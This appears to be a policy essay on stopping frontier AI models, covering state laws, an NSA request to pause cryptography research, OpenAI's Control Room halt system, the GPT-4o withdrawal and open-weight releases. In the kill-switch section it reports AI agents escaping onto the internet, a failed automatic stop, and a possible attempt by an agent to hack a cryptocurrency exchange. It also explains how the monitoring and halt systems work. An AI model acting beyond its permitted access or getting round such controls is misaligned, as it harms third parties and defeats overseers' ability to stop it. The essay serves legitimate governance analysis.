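The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may become a competent supervisor, but the law does not let it block a release. When Bores ran for Congress, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would spend heavily against him. Spending on elections is legal and common, but it also gives other legislators reason to think they might face similar opposition if they support a deployment ban.

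Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could remove even these rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to win in court or persuade Congress. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026, and Not For Private Gain still treated SB 53's penalties as enforceable in September. Pre-emption would take away the two states' incident reports and their ability to hold companies to published promises, but not an express power to stop a model, which they had already given up.

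### The NSA's request

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, and that as of 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

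Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing on the relevant mathematics much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

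OpenAI and Anthropic answered with a public joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards built to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. But restricting access comes close to the second part of the NSA's request, so the two sides may have reached a compromise. The White House promoted the statement, so it probably did not think the companies were defying it.

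If they had refused outright, the government would have had trouble finding a law to compel them. The NSA has no general authority to regulate private research, and other agencies' powers are poorly suited to the case.

| Existing power | What the government can do with it | Why it might not stop this research |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before software or technical knowledge goes abroad or to foreign nationals in the US | They govern transfers, so a team of Americans could carry on |
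| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Congress wrote it to direct production, and a ban on research would be a novel use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and the research is domestic |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application | It applies only if somebody applies for a patent |
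| Classification rules | Make information secret | They cover information that the government owns, controls or commissions |

Export controls look like the strongest of these laws. They already cover some software for defeating encryption, and AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so requiring a licence for sharing work with them could break up a research team without banning its work. The Commerce Department's June order had a similarly wide effect, although it was aimed only at foreign users of Claude. Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the general gap in the law, because the Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about them secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. There is no equivalent law for codebreaking. Any order not to publish would also face a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment protects scientific speech.

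The NSA has run into these limits before. In 1978 it got the Patent Office to put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The office lifted the order within months, after an outcry. The NSA then turned to persuasion, and in 1981 a group of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

Persuasion may work better on AI companies than it did on professors. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no models and doesn't explain how a rejection works, so this is weak evidence for what he calls "a secret regulatory regime". But the companies have good reason to listen, because they want government contracts and cooperation on security, and they saw the Pentagon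 exclude Anthropic from military work after the company refused a demand. The NSA may have a good chance of being obeyed despite having little formal authority over this research, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had a clear legal right that it could not make effective.

An informal request also has advantages for the government over an order. A private phone call gives a court little to review, whereas Judge Lin could strike down the government-wide ban on Claude because officials had announced it and written down their reasons. The public can't tell whether the companies complied, and a later administration could drop the arrangement without telling anyone.

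A formal arrangement might be safer for the companies. Two competitors that agree to hold back research risk an antitrust lawsuit, even if an intelligence agency suggested the agreement. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against such lawsuits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. Neither the press reports nor the joint statement mentions an agreement of this kind.

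## Switching off a model that people use

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Fifteen months earlier it had removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and a day later Altman promised angry customers that he would bring it back. OpenAI had the right and the technical ability to withdraw GPT-4o, but it was unwilling to keep the model away once people protested. A developer that has published a model's weights, by contrast, may want to stop the model but have no way to do so.

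### From alarm to confirmed stop

To stop a model, somebody has to detect a problem, recognise that it matters, give the order, carry it out, and confirm that every copy has stopped. A failure at any step can leave the model running. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw several warnings but did not recognise how serious they were. When another agent got online on 20 September, the order failed at a later step. Stan (2026) gives the times in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

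| Step | What happened on 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot |
| Recognise its importance | A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later |
| Give the order | The run should have stopped automatically |
| Carry it out | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert |
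| Confirm that everything has stopped | OpenAI halted all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |

Acknowledging an alert may mean only that someone has seen it. It's unclear what the staff did in the next two and a half hours, or whether they knew that the automatic stop had failed. If they thought it had worked, they would have had little reason to hurry.

It is easy to neglect checking that a stop worked, because it seems to have worked once the alarms go quiet. In July, OpenAI took nine days after discovering its part in the break-in to find and shut down the last version of the models involved. Doubts remain about September too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.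 OpenAI had not replied to questions about this. If Transluce is right, OpenAI may have needed to stop more than the one run it stopped by hand.

The early steps usually take longest. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of that. In the most serious cases, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. If both steps took the full time and a 35-second halt followed, the model would run for slightly more than an hour, and the halt would account for about 1% of that time. A faster switch would barely help then, but it would help a lot if software gave the order immediately.

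Reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July 2026. Orders to stop depend on this kind of monitoring.

### OpenAI's Control Room

The new halt system is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop them when a safety or security concern arises.

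A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. The monitoring software sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop. Whenever a job requests more output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if that permission has been cancelled. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because those computers briefly store a copy of each permission. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

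If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the computers reject all requests until it is working again, so an agent or an employee can't keep a job running by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room could interrupt a lot of legitimate research, so OpenAI's engineers have a strong reason to keep it reliable and may be tempted to ask for exceptions.

The system cuts off the model's output, but that doesn't always end what the model has started. It doesn't recall an email that an agent has already sent. A program the agent has launched on someone else's computer could keep running without further output from the model, and the computer's owner would have to find it.

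The 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT either, because Control Room is for research jobs. According to 凤凰网, it covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI describes it more broadly, as connecting every research job that runs a model. The models that customers use run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for emergencies and for taking a model down. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how long a takedown would take.

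The monitoring software can pause a research job automatically if the risk is high enough. Otherwise staff decide, and for the most serious alerts the August rule gives the decision to the safety, security and research teams. It is wise to give this authority to so many people, because an engineer on duty at night can act without first contacting Altman. It is less clear who can order a restart, or who could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of customers. The board's safety committee can require a halt to a release, but there is no public sign that its members can use Control Room themselves.

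OpenAI says it built the system to keep working even when other systems fail. After September, it would be useful to see drill results that show whether the system meets that design goal. There doesn't seem to be any public information on how often OpenAI tests a full stop, how many tests have failed, or whether anyone outside the company has watched one. OpenAI's reported attacks on its own defences mainly tested whether models could get out, rather than whether staff could stop them afterwards.

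Politicians have made different proposals about who should control such a switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the US Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the switch with the companies. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered California's officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty.

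Regular checks are probably the most useful part of these proposals, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop in September and it didn't work. Stan also reports experts' doubts that one switch could stop a large commercial model. Such models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers also design these data centres so that no single failure takes the service down.

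### GPT-4o leaves and comes back

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most users until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. GPT-4o and several other older models disappeared from each customer's account when it received GPT-5. ChatGPT moved old conversations to the nearest equivalent new model. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no transition period.

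OpenAI had a reasonable motive for the change. Many customers had stuck with the default without noticing that better models existed, and GPT-5 was meant to replace the confusing menu of models by choosing a suitable one for each question. But some customers had chosen GPT-4o on purpose. One wrote on Reddit that it had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". The post accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

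Altman gave way at about noon in California on 8 August, writing on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan and watch how many people used it. By 12 August, GPT-4o was in the model menu by default for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to departing customers, though it is unclear how many cancelled.

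The users' protest combined what Hirschman called exit and voice, and it worked faster than the employees' revolt of 2023. It was also easy for OpenAI to give in. The company had never stopped running GPT-4o for software developers, who reach its models through a separate interface (the API), so it only had to restore the model to the menu for other users. People are more likely to protest a stop that managers can undo within days, because they know the protest might succeed.

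Two studies of the #Keep4o campaign help explain what people were defending. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's behaviour, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. Since 6% described both, roughly a third of the posts described at least one. Other users objected to losing a choice they thought was theirs as customers.

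*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by subject. Around 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical customers, so neither study shows how many of the 700 million cared. But the share of posts about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness suggests that the company made the protest worse by the way it handled the removal.

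There was also a safety argument for withdrawing GPT-4o. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without any planning by the model, because people grow fond of a model trained to be pleasant and then defend it against the company that trained it.

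That paper interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. This seems too sweeping, since someone who has spent months fitting a model into a business has an ordinary reason to complain when it disappears overnight. Even where the attachment was unhealthy, abruptly removing the model could hurt the people OpenAI was worried about. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, made this point about customers who already relied on the model for life advice.

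### The second withdrawal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave two main reasons. The first was that newer models now offered what people had missed, including a choice of tone and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The second was that retiring old models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

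The 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o came to 700,000 people out of 700 million. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people with access, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure) and the percentage counted all users, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o were doing so. They were still a small minority, and OpenAI could accept disappointing them.

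Fifteen days is short for "plenty of notice", but in practice customers had six months' warning, since anyone who followed the events of August knew the model might not last. OpenAI also staggered the withdrawal.

| Date | What OpenAI did with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Began removing it from ChatGPT without notice |
| 12 August 2025 | Had it back by default for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement |
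| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT but kept it in the API |
| 23 October 2026 | Planned end of the oldest version in the API |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of GPT-4o in the API |

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives the last date, by which the whole withdrawal will have taken more than 17 months. When OpenAI replaces a model, businesses and universities can switch on access to selected older models for a limited time while they finish projects and adapt their tools, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

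This time the protest did not bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT. One case isn't enough to tell whether this was because of the notice, the better substitutes or the passage of time, and some of the angriest customers had presumably already left. But an invented example can illustrate how such measures affect a company's incentives.

Suppose a million subscribers, each paying $20 a month, use an old model that costs $1 million a month to run. If the company removes it overnight and 15% of them cancel, it loses $3 million a month to save $1 million, so it will probably restore the model. If it gives three months' notice, offers a good substitute and loses only 3% of them, it gives up $600,000 a month to save $1 million, so the removal is worth keeping in place. Users' dependence raises C, the cost of using the veto in the first section's simple model, and preparation lowers it.

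A dangerous model is harder to withdraw this way, because a company that finds a serious flaw can't wait three months. But it can prepare a substitute in advance. Customers resented it when OpenAI moved old conversations to GPT-5 in August 2025, but a company needs that kind of automatic replacement in an emergency. A hospital or bank could also test its software on a second model before anything goes wrong. The developer can also withdraw part of a service, for example by disabling a model's internet access while people keep using it to edit text. Customers would still complain, and the company would need a public reason they could understand, which OpenAI's board failed to give its staff in 2023.

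### Weights that nobody can recall

In October 2026 the campaign for GPT-4o was still going, and some of its members had changed their demand. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that on 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights under a suitable licence, without its training data or methods. Its admirers could then keep the model without OpenAI having to pay to run it.

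They could keep it because OpenAI could no longer take it away. A company that hosts a model runs it on computers it owns or rents, so it can stop answering requests. Published weights are files that anyone with a copy and suitable computers can go on using, as with DeepSeek's models in Italy.

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot was right to take this precaution before publishing the weights, because nobody can now switch the model off if they decide that 81% is too dangerous. People who have the weights can also train the model further, and may be able to restore some of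 the skill Moonshot removed.

Asking people to delete their copies wouldn't solve the problem. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it when asked, ten copies are left, and any of the ten owners can make more. Those owners are also likely to be the people who least want to give the model up.

Stopping a model after its weights are published can still reduce ordinary use. Websites can remove the files, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many casual users would lose access. A criminal group or a government with its own computers would keep access, and for safety, those are the most important users to stop. Theft has the same effect as publication, which is why Anthropic's early safety policy strongly emphasized protecting model weights.

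Publishing the model also has benefits. Researchers can study it closely, businesses can run it without sending their data to another company, and customers don't have to fear that it will suddenly be withdrawn, as GPT-4o was. Whether those benefits justify the risk depends on how much the ability to withdraw the model is worth.

Suppose a release brings benefits worth 10, and there is a 5% chance that it reveals a danger that would do harm worth 300. If the company hosts the model and could withdraw it in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the expected harm is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and the release is worthwhile. If the company publishes the weights and can prevent none of the harm, the expected harm is 0.05 × 300 = 15, and it should not publish. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases. If six months of hosted use reveal no danger and the chance of danger falls to 1%, the expected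 harm from publishing falls to 3, and the company could reasonably publish the weights.

Once weights are published, the costly later stop that Aghion and Tirole describe is no longer possible, so anyone with a veto over publication has to use it before the upload. Moonshot released the model 12 days before publishing its weights. It could have cancelled the upload if early users had found something alarming, but 12 days is a short time to find dangers that take months of experiment to discover.

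### What companies promised in Seoul

A veto before publication works only if someone has agreed to use it. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but not Moonshot, promised to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

This promise applies at the right time, before any weights are public, because it covers development as well as release. Many of the policies that companies later adopted contain a similar promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development when a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards against it are ready. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported that it "remains committed to fulfilling" what it had promised, and pointed to its Preparedness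 Framework.

But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the agreement lets no outsider order a halt. It also makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company take such rivals into account. This is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the agreement it signed, unless Anthropic treats a risk as tolerable when other companies would create the same risk anyway.
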